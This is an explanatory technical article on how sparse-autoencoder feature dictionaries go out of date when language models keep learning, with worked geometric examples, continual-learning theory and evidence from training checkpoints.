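# Feature dictionaries for AI systems that keep learning during deployment

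## What a feature dictionary is, and how a model can change while in use

A feature dictionary translates the internal activity of a neural network, which consists of long lists of numbers, into a short list of recognisable properties, such as "this text is in French" or "this code contains a security flaw". It is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on recorded activity from the first. They use it to monitor a model for particular concepts and to change the model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing one of them.

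Fitting a dictionary normally assumes that the model won't change. Researchers record activity from one version of the model, train the SAE on the recordings, attach a short description to each entry, and then rely on both the entries and the descriptions. If the model keeps learning during deployment, the assumption fails, because its weights (the numerical parameters learned during training) are no longer the ones that produced the recordings.

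### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has an activation, a vector of typically thousands of numbers. Reading those numbers one at a time reveals little, because a single position in the vector, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated properties.

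Dictionary methods rest on another reading, the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, and the hypothesis gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write the activation a for an input x as a weighted sum:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

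The vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength with which the model encodes feature i. The number fᵢ(x) measures how much of that feature is present in the input x. Further training can rotate φᵢ or change its length. Any component still fitted to the old φᵢ, such as an old dictionary, then reads a wrong value, even if the information is still intact in the activation.

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can represent more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which they called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one direction also picks up some of whatever lies along the overlapping ones.

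*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three features lie in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first is active, with strength t, then reading along the three directions returns t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct answer. If all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore works for features that are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. In superposition, a feature also cannot move very far without changing its overlap with its neighbours.

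### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo this packing. It has more entries than the activation has dimensions, and each entry is a latent. The word "feature" stays reserved for what the model itself represents, since whether a given latent matches a feature is a question for testing. For an activation h, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix U detects one latent, b shifts the thresholds, and z lists how strongly each latent fires. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is the direction that one latent writes back, c is a constant offset, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

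loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why both are needed: without the first term, the encoder could produce sparse codes that don't preserve the activation, and it could spread every activation over many small values if the second were missing. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token.

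A three-number activation shows the arithmetic. Let h = (1, 2, 3), and let the dictionary have four latents with these decoder directions:

- latent 1: (1, 1, 1)
- latent 2: (1, −1, −1)
- latent 3: (−1, 1, −1)
- latent 4: (−1, −1, 1)

Let each encoder row be one third of the matching direction, and set b and c to zero. (Real implementations usually scale the directions to length one, but whole numbers are easier to follow.) The encoder gives latent 1 the value (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. The other three values are −4/3, −2/3 and 0, so the ReLU outputs z = (2, 0, 0, 0). The decoder returns ĥ = (2, 2, 2). The squared error is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 2.2. One active latent therefore approximates the original three numbers.

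Actual dictionaries are far larger. The survey by Shi and colleagues lists Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever fire. The Gemma Scope paper warns that many latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not prove that 30 million features exist. Even a new dictionary is an estimate, and the effect of the model's later learning adds to the dictionary's initial error.

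Four further terms recur in the evidence.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. It is 0 when the dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly and 1 when it does no better than always returning the average activation. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, which is an FVU of 0.35 or less.

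L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. In one standard comparison of dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, L0 is between 40 and 200, so fewer than one latent in 300 is active on a typical token.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples to read one chosen property from activations. It can detect only the property they chose, but it often does so better than a dictionary. On a chess-playing model, probes scored 0.98 at classifying properties of the board, while the best dictionaries scored 0.48.

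A crosscoder is a dictionary trained jointly on several sets of activations, with one shared list of latents and a separate decoder direction for each set. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) to compare layers and models. It treats two representations as the same feature if they are active on the same data, even if their directions differ, so it is suitable for following a feature through a change in the model. The latents of two separately trained SAEs don't correspond in this way, because their order is arbitrary.

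### Three rates of change

How soon a model changes after its feature dictionary is built depends on which part of the model is learning. Some parts can change within a single document, some between sessions, and some only when the developer retrains the model.

Fast weights are parameters, or a matrix that serves as memory, that the model rewrites as it reads by taking small learning steps on the text. The ordinary parameters, called slow weights, stay frozen. A standard transformer keeps a growing store of entries for all the earlier tokens. Fast-weight models replace this store with a fixed-size memory, as *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) describes. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, extend the same description to selective state-space models, which also compress their context into a fixed-size state. How often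 the weights are updated depends on the design. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, report that earlier systems updated on every token or every 16 to 64 tokens, whereas their own system updates in chunks of about two thousand to one million tokens.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a current example, TTT-E2E, a language model built at sizes up to 3 billion parameters. The model takes one learning step per 1,000 tokens, or about 128 steps over a text of 128,000 tokens, and returns to the same learned starting weights for each new text. A dictionary fitted at those starting weights therefore matches the model at the start of every text, and any mismatch that builds up disappears when the text ends. TTT-E2E updates only certain layers in the last quarter of the network, so in the layers before that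 quarter, the same input produces the same activations throughout.

Updating a model's weights does not always give it much usable knowledge. The experiments in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) applied gradient updates to two Qwen models while they processed long documents, then removed all but the last 2,000 tokens from the context. The updated weights recovered none of the accuracy lost by removing the earlier text. In a test with 100 edited facts, accuracy was 0.80 with the fact in the prompt and 0.30 with the fact only in the weights. The number of update steps is therefore a poor guide to how far a model's features have moved, and the movement has to be measured directly.

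Memory can persist between sessions as stored text or as changes to the model's weights, and the two pose different problems. Most deployed assistants store text. According to *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), production systems overwhelmingly leave the weights frozen for each user, and coding assistants typically condense old conversation into summaries that they carry forward. When a session ends, the assistant discards the full conversation but keeps the summary until a later round of condensing rewrites it. The network that the dictionary describes is unchanged, although the carried text can still alter what it computes.

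The second form keeps the memory in weights. The same paper proposes moving the content of past sessions into the model's parameters, and reports that this preserved 80.4% of the knowledge from ten long software-development sessions, compared with 36.8% after three rounds of summarising. Fast weights can also serve as this memory if nothing resets them. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a memory that read 4 million tokens from each of six subject areas in turn, while the slow weights stayed frozen. Predictions improved in each area after the model had read it, but later areas often overwrote the gain. Without a scheduled reset to return the model to the state the dictionary describes, old content is lost only as new content displaces it, and a dictionary updated after the second area could be out of date by the third.

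Slow weights change when a developer retrains the model to add knowledge or adjust its behaviour. These updates accumulate. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), each new fact goes into weights that earlier updates have already altered, and the weights return to their starting values only if the developer restores an old version. One familiar kind of retraining turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Even after this step, a matching dictionary may not be available. Shi and colleagues note a benchmark that, for this reason, applied a base-model dictionary to the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-2B. The weights stay fixed between updates, and the time between updates depends on the developer's release schedule.

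### Four ways a dictionary goes out of date

A frozen dictionary is an SAE that researchers fit to one version of a model and apply unchanged to later versions. Features drift when their direction, strength or meaning changes over time, and staleness is the accuracy that the frozen dictionary loses as a result. The loss can take four forms:

- Reconstruction worsens. The activations move into directions that the decoder cannot write back, and ĥ becomes a poorer copy of h.
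- A latent fires on the wrong inputs. The model still represents the feature, but the latent now misses some cases of it or responds to other features.
- A label becomes false although the latent still fires. The latent may be as regular as before, but the direction it reads now carries another property, or plays another part in producing the output.
- New features have no latent. The model has learned to represent something for which the dictionary has no entry.

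The first two can occur together. Suppose that researchers have labelled latent 1 in the small dictionary above "French text" and latent 2 "German text", and that the activation (1, 2, 3) came from a French sentence. After further training, the same sentence produces (3, 1, −1). The frozen encoder now gives latent 1 the value 1, half of what it was, and latent 2 also the value 1. The reconstruction is (2, 0, 0), and its squared error has risen from 2 to 3. The label on latent 2 also wrongly indicates that the sentence contains German.

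For the first failure there is a precise measure. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares successive generations of models trained on synthetic or on real data, and defines a staleness penalty: the reconstruction error of the original dictionary on the current activations, minus the error of a dictionary ideally adapted to them. In the linear version that the paper analyses, a dictionary is a projection P onto the k directions that hold the most variance. If Σₜ is the covariance of the activations at generation t, the penalty is

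S(t) = tr[(Pₜ − P₀)Σₜ]

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The penalty is never negative, because Pₜ is by definition the best projection for Σₜ. Subtracting the adapted dictionary's error matters. Activations can become harder to reconstruct for any dictionary of that size, and a raw rise in FVU would blame the old dictionary for that as well.

Neither FVU nor this penalty can detect a false label. Suppose further training makes the model swap two directions, so that French text now lies along (1, −1, −1) and German text along (1, 1, 1). Both labels are now wrong. A French sentence with the activation (2, −2, −2) makes latent 2 fire with strength 2, and the reconstruction is perfect. If the two languages are equally common and equally strong in the data, the whole collection of activations is the same as before the swap, so FVU, L0 and the covariance are unchanged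 and the penalty is zero.

A label can also become inaccurate even if activations at the dictionary's own layer have not changed. An SAE is applied to activations at one point in the network, so if learning alters only later layers, every latent fires exactly as before, but the feature's effect on the output may be different. In a design such as TTT-E2E, the FVU of an SAE placed below the updated layers would stay constant from the first token to the last, however much those layers had changed.

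A latent can fire incorrectly without being noticed because another latent compensates. Shi and colleagues describe this effect, known as absorption, in which a general latent does not fire on some of its cases and a more specific latent handles the reconstruction there. The reconstruction is as good as before, but anyone monitoring the general latent misses those cases. A latent can also fail to fire even when its direction is still right. In a synthetic test that the survey reviews, 22 latents closely matched known features in direction. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of them never fired when their feature was present, compared with as many as 17 in a degraded dictionary.

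FVU barely rises when a dictionary lacks a new feature that is rare or weak, because FVU weights everything by variance. If a new feature appears on one token in 10,000 and is as strong there as the total variance of an average activation, leaving it out adds about 0.0001 to the FVU. A component with little variance can still be important. The same survey reports an experiment on a proprietary model in which the experimenters exchanged one component of selected concept vectors for the matching component of a different concept. The component held a median of 6 to 7% of the vectors' variance, but exchanging it brought the different concept into the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials. Exchanging the rest of the vector did so on 5%. No outside group appears to have replicated the result, but it illustrates how much behaviour a reconstruction score could fail to capture.

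The reverse error is also possible. FVU can rise because the model has added activity that no one monitors, even though the latents that matter to a user still fire correctly. Even on an unchanged model, a dictionary can have a good FVU and miss nearly all the underlying features. In one of the synthetic tests that Shi and colleagues discuss, two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of 3,200 known directions. Other SAE types did much better on the same data, so this result doesn't hold for dictionaries in general.

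Each failure therefore requires its own check, and some checks take more work than others. A program can monitor reconstruction continuously using only fresh activations. Checking whether a latent fires wrongly requires examples whose correct answer is known. Checking a doubtful label requires new examples and, if the latent's role in the output is in question, changing the latent and observing what the model does. Rereading the strongest examples provides only weak evidence, because in an older experiment on the language model BERT, people found a pattern in the top examples of 82% of randomly chosen directions, compared with 80% of the model's own coordinates. To find features that have no latent, researchers have to train something new, such as a second dictionary or a crosscoder.

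Training and testing a dictionary takes time, during which the model may go on learning. Two published protocols for Gemma-2-2B train each dictionary on 500 million tokens, and a standard set of eight tests takes about 110 minutes per dictionary on one consumer graphics card. TTT-E2E takes a learning step every 1,000 tokens, so a model of that kind would make 500,000 updates while processing 500 million tokens. Most of those updates are lost at the next reset, and some may hardly change the features. Retraining the slow weights makes a lasting change, but there is a pause in which to respond to it. For every kind of learning, the practical question is whether the dictionary becomes outdated faster than its users can check and renew it.

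## The geometry of moving features

When a feature moves, the damage to a frozen dictionary depends on how far the feature moves and what already lies in that direction. An example with one feature and two latents is enough to show both effects.

### One feature and two latents

Suppose a model represents "French text" with strength 1 along some direction, and a dictionary's latent A, labelled "French text", has exactly that direction. Each latent in this example outputs the projection of the activation onto its direction if that projection is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The threshold stops the latent from firing on weak interference. For a French sentence, latent A outputs 1 and the reconstruction is perfect.

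Further training then rotates the feature by an angle θ. The activation for the same sentence now has a component of cos θ along A and a component of sin θ at right angles to it. If no latent has the perpendicular direction, the dictionary recovers only the part along A. The activation still has length 1, so the unexplained share of its squared length is sin²θ, which is 3% at 10° and 25% at 30°. At 60° the projection onto A drops to the threshold, so latent A stops firing and the unexplained share jumps from 75% to 100%.

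The outcome is different if the feature rotates towards the direction of a latent B, labelled "German text", which is perpendicular to A:

| Rotation | Output of A | Unexplained, no latent B | Output of B, if present | Unexplained, with latent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 10° | 0.98 | 3% | 0 | 3% |
| 25° | 0.91 | 18% | 0 | 18% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 50% | 0.71 | 0% |
| 65° | 0 | 100% | 0.91 | 18% |
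| 90° | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |

Between 30° and 60° both latents fire and together reconstruct the activation exactly, but the dictionary now shows one feature as two and labels a French sentence both French and German. From 60° onwards only latent B fires. At 90° the reconstruction is perfect again, but the only active label is wrong. The reconstruction error climbs to 25%, falls to zero, returns to 25% and falls to zero again, so someone tracking only the error could easily mistake the last stage for a recovery. Tracking L0 would hardly help, because the feature's contribution to it goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, a small change when perhaps a hundred latents are active on every token.

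In real models too, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when its labels are false. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters, each trained from different random starting values. After he aligned the copies with one rotation per pair, a dictionary from one copy explained 85 to 99% of the variance in the others. But the firing strengths of individual latents on the same text correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, depending on the layer. In a much smaller model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored 94 to 98%, so a high score doesn't require the activations to contain the labelled features. These tests compared separately trained models, so the figures don't measure how often an update makes labels false.

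### Shared and separate movement

Suppose now that the French and German features start along A and B and that both rotate by 45° in the same direction. Both labels become unreliable, but rotating every new activation back by 45° before it enters the dictionary restores the output of both latents. This works for any number of features if one rotation moves them all, because their lengths and the angles between them don't change.

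Finding this rotation requires only the activations of the old and new models on the same inputs, without any labels. Each row of a matrix Y holds an old activation, and the matching row of X holds the new one. The task is to find the matrix Q that minimizes ‖Y − XQ‖² subject to QᵀQ = I, which allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gives its solution. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ only stretches, then the best Q is UVᵀ.

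Separate movements are harder to undo. If the French feature rotates 30° towards the German one, which stays still, the angle between them shrinks from 90° to 60°, and no rotation can widen it again. A general linear map, which can also stretch and shear, can return French to A and keep German on B, but it may damage a third feature in the same plane. Suppose the update did not move "Italian text", which lies halfway between A and B, 45° from each. The map that repairs French would move Italian to about 20° from A.

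This is the normal situation in superposition. A linear map on m dimensions can restore at most m features that have moved independently, and restoring those m determines what it does to all the others. As two features move closer together, the map also has to stretch the space more to separate them, which amplifies noise. If French rotates the full 90° and coincides with German, no map can separate them.

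There is some evidence on how much of the movement in trained networks is shared. McCann applied a dictionary across two checkpoints of Pythia-70m from a single training run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A dictionary trained on the matching checkpoint had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.09. The mismatched dictionary had an FVU of 1.86, much worse than always returning the average activation, but one fitted rotation reduced this to 0.27, removing about nine-tenths of the excess error. The rotation was large, equivalent to turning a typical direction by about 44°, averaged over all 512 dimensions. The remaining error was still three times the normal level, and the test covered one layer and nearly the whole training of a tiny model. A modest update to a finished model might give quite different results.

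Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, studied later learning more directly, in an image classifier. They trained an SAE after each task, kept it frozen while the classifier learned further tasks, and counted the latents that had been regularly active on the old task's images but no longer were. They then fitted one linear map from the new activations back to the old ones (realignment), and many of these latents became active again. With one training method, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of its earlier version, almost none stayed inactive on a two-task benchmark.

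The map recovered less under plain fine-tuning, and over a sequence of ten tasks it recovered somewhat less as more tasks followed. A simple nonlinear map did not do significantly better. Classifiers trained on the new activations could still predict every silent latent to some degree, so no latent's information had disappeared completely. Filus and colleagues therefore attribute much of the apparent loss to roughly linear movement, and the rest to changes that are harder to reverse.

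Realignment repairs the input to the dictionary, but the fitted rotation is not a full account of what happened inside the model. *PRISM* (2026), which bounds how much worse a compressed or fine-tuned language model performs than its original, measures the mismatch of the activations separately from the mismatch at the output layer. The best-fitting rotation minimises the activation mismatch, but it generally increases the output-layer mismatch if the output layer has hardly changed. So if training leaves the output layer fixed, there is reason to doubt that all the features just before it have rotated together.

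### Capacity, and what a reader can recover

Whether a moved feature is still readable depends on its neighbours. Masip and colleagues treat every change to a feature vector φᵢ as a rotation, a change of length (scaling) or both, and follow the effect on the feature's allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / [(φᵢ·φ₁)² + (φᵢ·φ₂)² + … + (φᵢ·φₙ)²]

The dot product φᵢ·φⱼ is zero for perpendicular vectors, so a feature that is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Overlap with other features adds terms to the denominator and lowers its capacity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes capacity as the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives, and shows that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. The three features at 120° in the earlier example have a capacity of 2/3 each, which adds up to exactly 2. When the total is at its limit, one feature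 can gain capacity only if others lose it.

Masip and colleagues describe three kinds of damage, and the French and German features can illustrate each.

- **Overlap.** As French rotates towards German, its capacity is 1/(1 + sin²θ). It drops from 1 to 0.97 at 10° and to 0.80 at 30°, and German loses the same amount without moving.
- **Fading.** If French, already at 30°, also shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops from 0.80 to 0.50, while German's rises from 0.80 to 0.94. Had the two been perpendicular, the shrinking would have left both capacities at 1.
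- **Readout misalignment.** If French rotates into an empty direction, its capacity stays at 1, but anything that still reads along A receives only cos θ. The same happens if the feature changes length. At half strength, latent A would be silent even with no rotation at all.

Refitting the reader corrects misalignment, but Masip and colleagues hold that later layers cannot recover lost capacity. That conclusion applies to linear readers. A threshold, such as a sparse autoencoder's ReLU, can still filter out interference when few features are active together. A capacity below 1 therefore makes a feature harder for a latent to read, but not necessarily impossible.

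A frozen dictionary is in effect a large set of fixed readouts, whereas training may change the model's later layers together with the features they read. The dictionary can therefore become badly misaligned even when the model has lost nothing it had learned.

### How a learning step moves a feature

To find out which features move, Masip and colleagues analyse a small model they call the feature-reader model. Each input is a list of known feature activations fᵢ(x), none of them negative. The model forms the usual weighted sum of feature vectors, and a linear probe w turns it into a prediction:

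ŷ(x) = w·[f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ]

The model first learns task A, then task B with a new probe. Training adjusts both the probe and the feature vectors so as to reduce ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the correct answer. Three quantities describe the situation, with E standing for an average over the inputs of the task in training:

- contribution, βᵢ = E[y fᵢ], or how well feature i predicts the correct answer
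- alignment, γᵢ = w·φᵢ, or how strongly the probe relies on feature i
- co-activation, Σᵢⱼ = E[fᵢ fⱼ], or how much features i and j are active together

Now let eᵢ = (γ₁Σᵢ₁ + γ₂Σᵢ₂ + … + γₙΣᵢₙ) − βᵢ. This is the average of the prediction error multiplied by the activation of feature i. The gradient theorem gives the expected change from one learning step of size η:

Δφᵢ = −η eᵢ w

Δw = −η (e₁φ₁ + e₂φ₂ + … + eₙφₙ)

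A feature moves towards the probe if predictions are too low when it is present, which makes eᵢ negative, and away from the probe if they are too high. At the same time, the probe moves towards or away from a weighted sum of the features.

Suppose French, at (1, 0) along latent A, is the only active feature, with an average squared activation of 1. The new task's probe is (0, 1), the direction of latent B. French's contribution to the new task is 0.5, and η is 0.2. The alignment starts at 0, so e = −0.5 and the first step moves the feature to (1, 0.1), a rotation of just under 6°. If the probe stays fixed, further steps bring the feature close to (1, 0.5), where the error is zero and the feature stops moving. By then it has rotated about 27° and grown 12% longer. Latent A still outputs exactly 1, because the feature moved only perpendicular to it, and latent B remains just below its threshold.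 The label is still correct, but 20% of the activation is unexplained.

According to the theorem, every feature moves along the same line, w, but the distance depends on the feature's own eᵢ. Some features may move a long way and others not at all, so the movement is not a shared rotation.

In the best case, tasks A and B use completely different features. The features of task A are then never active during task B, so their co-activations and contributions are zero, eᵢ is zero, and the features stay where they were. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks parameters slightly at every step, still weakens them. In the example, a decay of 0.01% per step would bring an unused feature below half strength after about 7,000 steps, and its latent would stop activating.

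The theorem predicts large movements in the worst case, when a feature is active in both tasks, occurs with features the new probe relies on, and has opposite roles in the two tasks. A feature that is active in the new task but irrelevant to it is also at risk, because nothing in the new task rewards keeping it readable.

Adding probes makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer dimensions in which a feature is free from pressure. In an m-dimensional space, a single probe leaves m − 1 dimensions perpendicular to it, whereas p probes can leave as few as m − p dimensions perpendicular to all of them.

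Masip and colleagues also consider the case where all tasks share their probes. This is closer to a language model, which uses one output layer for everything. Learning new classes then adds a term that pushes active features away from the probes of the old classes. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the size of this term depends on the probability the model assigns to the old classes. The term nearly disappears once the model confidently separates old classes from new ones.

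They conjecture that fading is more common than rotation in deep networks, because earlier layers jointly determine a feature's vector. All of those layers have to stay coordinated to preserve the vector's direction, while a change in any one of them can weaken the feature.

### The toy experiments

Masip and colleagues tested these predictions on a model with 80 features in 20 dimensions, trained on five tasks in turn with five probes per task. Each feature was present in 10% of the inputs, so about eight were active at once. They measured forgetting as the average relative loss of accuracy on earlier tasks (0 is no loss, 1 is complete loss) and averaged the results over five random starts.

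Tasks with no features in common caused almost no forgetting, as the theorem predicts. When the tasks shared all their features, forgetting was 0.33 if the features had opposite roles and 0.21 if they had identical ones. The highest value, 0.36, occurred when the roles were unrelated. Opposite roles, the theory's worst case, therefore caused slightly less forgetting than unrelated roles, although the two values are close.

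The 0.21 for identical roles is surprising because the new tasks only reinforced what the model already had. New probes trained on the final activations showed almost no forgetting, so the features were intact. But they had become about 44% longer, and the old probes gave wrong results on them. Any frozen latent along such a feature would still fire on the right inputs, but too strongly, so an alarm set at a particular strength would give false alarms.

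Retraining the probes also separates misalignment from real loss in other settings. With half the features shared and unrelated roles, forgetting was 0.26 with the original probes and 0.12 with new ones, so more than half of the apparent loss was misalignment. With all features shared and opposite roles, new probes still showed a loss of 0.16, although the feature vectors had grown longer and their capacity had increased. Capacity alone evidently doesn't determine what a reader can recover. Masip and colleagues attribute the loss to repacking, in which learning the new tasks rearranged the features and interference that used to cancel out for the old task no longer did.

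When tasks shared features, adding probes increased both forgetting and the loss of capacity. Adding layers to the encoder had a more severe effect, eliminating much of the features' capacity. Deeper models forgot some of what they had learned even when tasks shared no features, because the feature vectors grew longer and the old probes decoded them incorrectly.

### A vision transformer on CIFAR-10

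In a real network nobody knows the features beforehand, so Masip and colleagues estimated them with a crosscoder. They used a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It had six layers and 128-dimensional activations. It learned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, as five successive tasks of two classes each: dog and truck, cat and automobile, horse and bird, frog and deer, airplane and ship. Each task had its own output layer, and the network trained for 100 passes through each task's data, without weight decay. They repeated the whole procedure from four random starts.

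After the last task, the researchers trained a crosscoder on the activations of all five saved versions of the network. It had 192 latents, six of which could be active on any patch. They used changes in a latent's decoder direction from one version to the next as a proxy for a feature's movement. For each task, they tracked the five latents with the highest product of contribution and alignment.

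Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned later ones. In the last layer, overlap between the important features stayed roughly constant, while their lengths grew during their own task and shrank afterwards. The exception was after the second task, when the lengths increased, probably because dogs and trucks share many features with cats and automobiles. The features remained active throughout, but their contributions changed, which resembles the theory's worst case.

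Fading and misalignment could both explain the loss of accuracy, so Masip and colleagues tried to correct the misalignment alone. They built a new output layer for each old task from the current decoder directions, weighted by the features' original importance. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others. They conclude that accuracy fell mainly because the features had faded, not simply because they had rotated out of alignment with the old output layers.

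The result varied with the layer and the training set-up. In the two earlier layers examined, features gained length and capacity as learning continued. In a repeat of the experiment with one output layer for all ten classes, lengths and alignments fell less sharply and overlap became the greater problem. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) also found the largest changes in the later stages of image networks, while the coarse organisation of classes persisted. The features a dictionary has to track might therefore be amplified in an early layer and faded in the last one.

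Masip and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the crosscoder's design is another reason for caution. Its encoder sums the activations of all five versions and gives each latent one value per image patch. It can therefore detect a change in a feature's direction or length, but not whether the feature responds to different images in different versions. Its training loss also penalises long decoder vectors, which could exaggerate fading in versions that make little use of a feature. With only 192 latents for 128 dimensions, some latents may well combine several features.

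### How far the assumptions hold

The analysis assumes that the complete list of features is known and fixed. It therefore doesn't cover how a dictionary goes out of date when new features appear or existing ones change meaning. Matching features between versions is also difficult in practice. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a feature found at one saved checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another.

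The feature-reader model also adjusts each feature vector directly, whereas training a real network changes its weights. One weight may help produce many features, so those features can move together. This could help explain why a single rotation repaired so much in McCann's test, even though the theorem predicts that every feature moves a different distance.

Other simplifications concern the data. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), another toy study of how features survive later learning, lists among its limitations that its tasks never share features and that all its features are equally rare. Masip and colleagues vary how many features the tasks share, but their features are also all equally rare. In a language model, some features are active on most tokens and others on one in a million, and the theorem implies that the common ones are under pressure far more often.

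Linear encoding is a reasonable approximation for many features but not for all. Masip and colleagues mention the days of the week, which language models can represent together in more than one dimension. If the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle, a rotation of about 51° within its plane puts Monday where Tuesday used to be. The circle itself is unchanged, so a dictionary with one latent per day would reconstruct it as well as before, but each day would activate the next day's latent. Masip and colleagues also question whether a feature that has faded is still linear.

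The theory covers two tasks with a clear boundary between them, and its theorem describes one step at a time. The experiments extend to five tasks, but a deployed model may learn from a continuous mixture of old and new material, which sometimes supports old features and sometimes puts pressure on them. Predicting the total movement over thousands of such steps requires knowing the data. Under the theorem, movement stops when the errors no longer correlate with any feature. This fits the observation in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that feature directions keep drifting after their meaning has settled and eventually stabilise within a training run. New material that the model predicts badly would start the movement again.

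## Evidence from saved training checkpoints

Measuring how far features move in a real language model requires several versions of the same model. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict general text. Researchers can fit a dictionary to each checkpoint and compare the dictionaries. This comparison gives only indirect evidence about deployment, because pretraining starts from random weights and so changes a model far more than deployment is likely to. Two dictionaries can also differ even when the model has not changed.

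### SAE-Track: a chain of dictionaries

The most detailed record comes from *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, posted in December 2024 and later revised). The paper applies its method, SAE-Track, to three Pythia models and two Stanford replications of GPT-2. The five models range from 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the main results are for one early layer of Pythia-410M.

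SAE-Track trains an SAE on the first checkpoint from random initial weights. The SAE for each later checkpoint starts with the previous SAE's weights (a warm start) and continues training on the new activations. Latent 500 in one SAE therefore develops from latent 500 in the previous one, and researchers can use its number to track it through the run.

The warm start also reduces the amount of data needed to train each later SAE. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each. These figures add up to about 1.1 billion tokens for the whole chain of nearly sixty dictionaries, compared with about 17 billion if each had needed 300 million. Xu and colleagues used every checkpoint up to about step 23,000 and every fifth one after that, so the later dictionaries are 5,000 training steps apart. Pythia trains on about 2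 million tokens per step, so the model trained on about 10 billion tokens between one of these later dictionaries and the next, while updating the dictionary took 15 million.

Xu and colleagues trained an SAE in the ordinary way on the final checkpoint and compared it with the last SAE in the chain. The two had similar loss, explained variance and L0, and the chain converged much faster. These three metrics are averages over the whole dictionary, so they show that the last dictionary is about as good as a new one, but not that each latent still follows the feature it began with.

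### The continuity theorem

Warm starting relies on activations changing only slightly from one learning step to the next, and Xu and colleagues give a theorem to support this. Let xₜ be the activation for one token in one context after t steps. The theorem makes two assumptions. The gradient is never longer than G, and moving the weights by a distance d changes the activation by at most L·d, for some constant L. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by at most ηG in one step, so

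‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ηLG

Any learning rate below ε/(LG) therefore keeps the change in one step below ε. For example, if L is 10, G is 1 and η is 0.0001, the activation moves by at most 0.001.

This limit applies to a single step, but a dictionary usually has to last for thousands. After 10,000 steps of 0.001, the activation could move by up to 10 if every step went the same way. If the steps went in unrelated directions, like a random walk, the typical distance would be 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1. For an activation of length 1, a movement of 0.1 at right angles is a rotation of about 6°, which would hardly affect how well a frozen dictionary works. A movement of 10 would overwhelm the original activation. Real training falls between the two, and it is closer to a straight line when the new data keep pushing a feature the same way.

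The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient before each step. Xu and colleagues present the theorem as an idealised motivation. They also list the gaps between saved checkpoints as one reason tracking can fail.

### Three phases and three patterns

Xu and colleagues work out what a latent responds to by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. They distinguish token-level latents, which fire mainly on one token such as "century", from concept-level latents, which fire on a group of related tokens. One concept-level latent, for user authentication, fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()".

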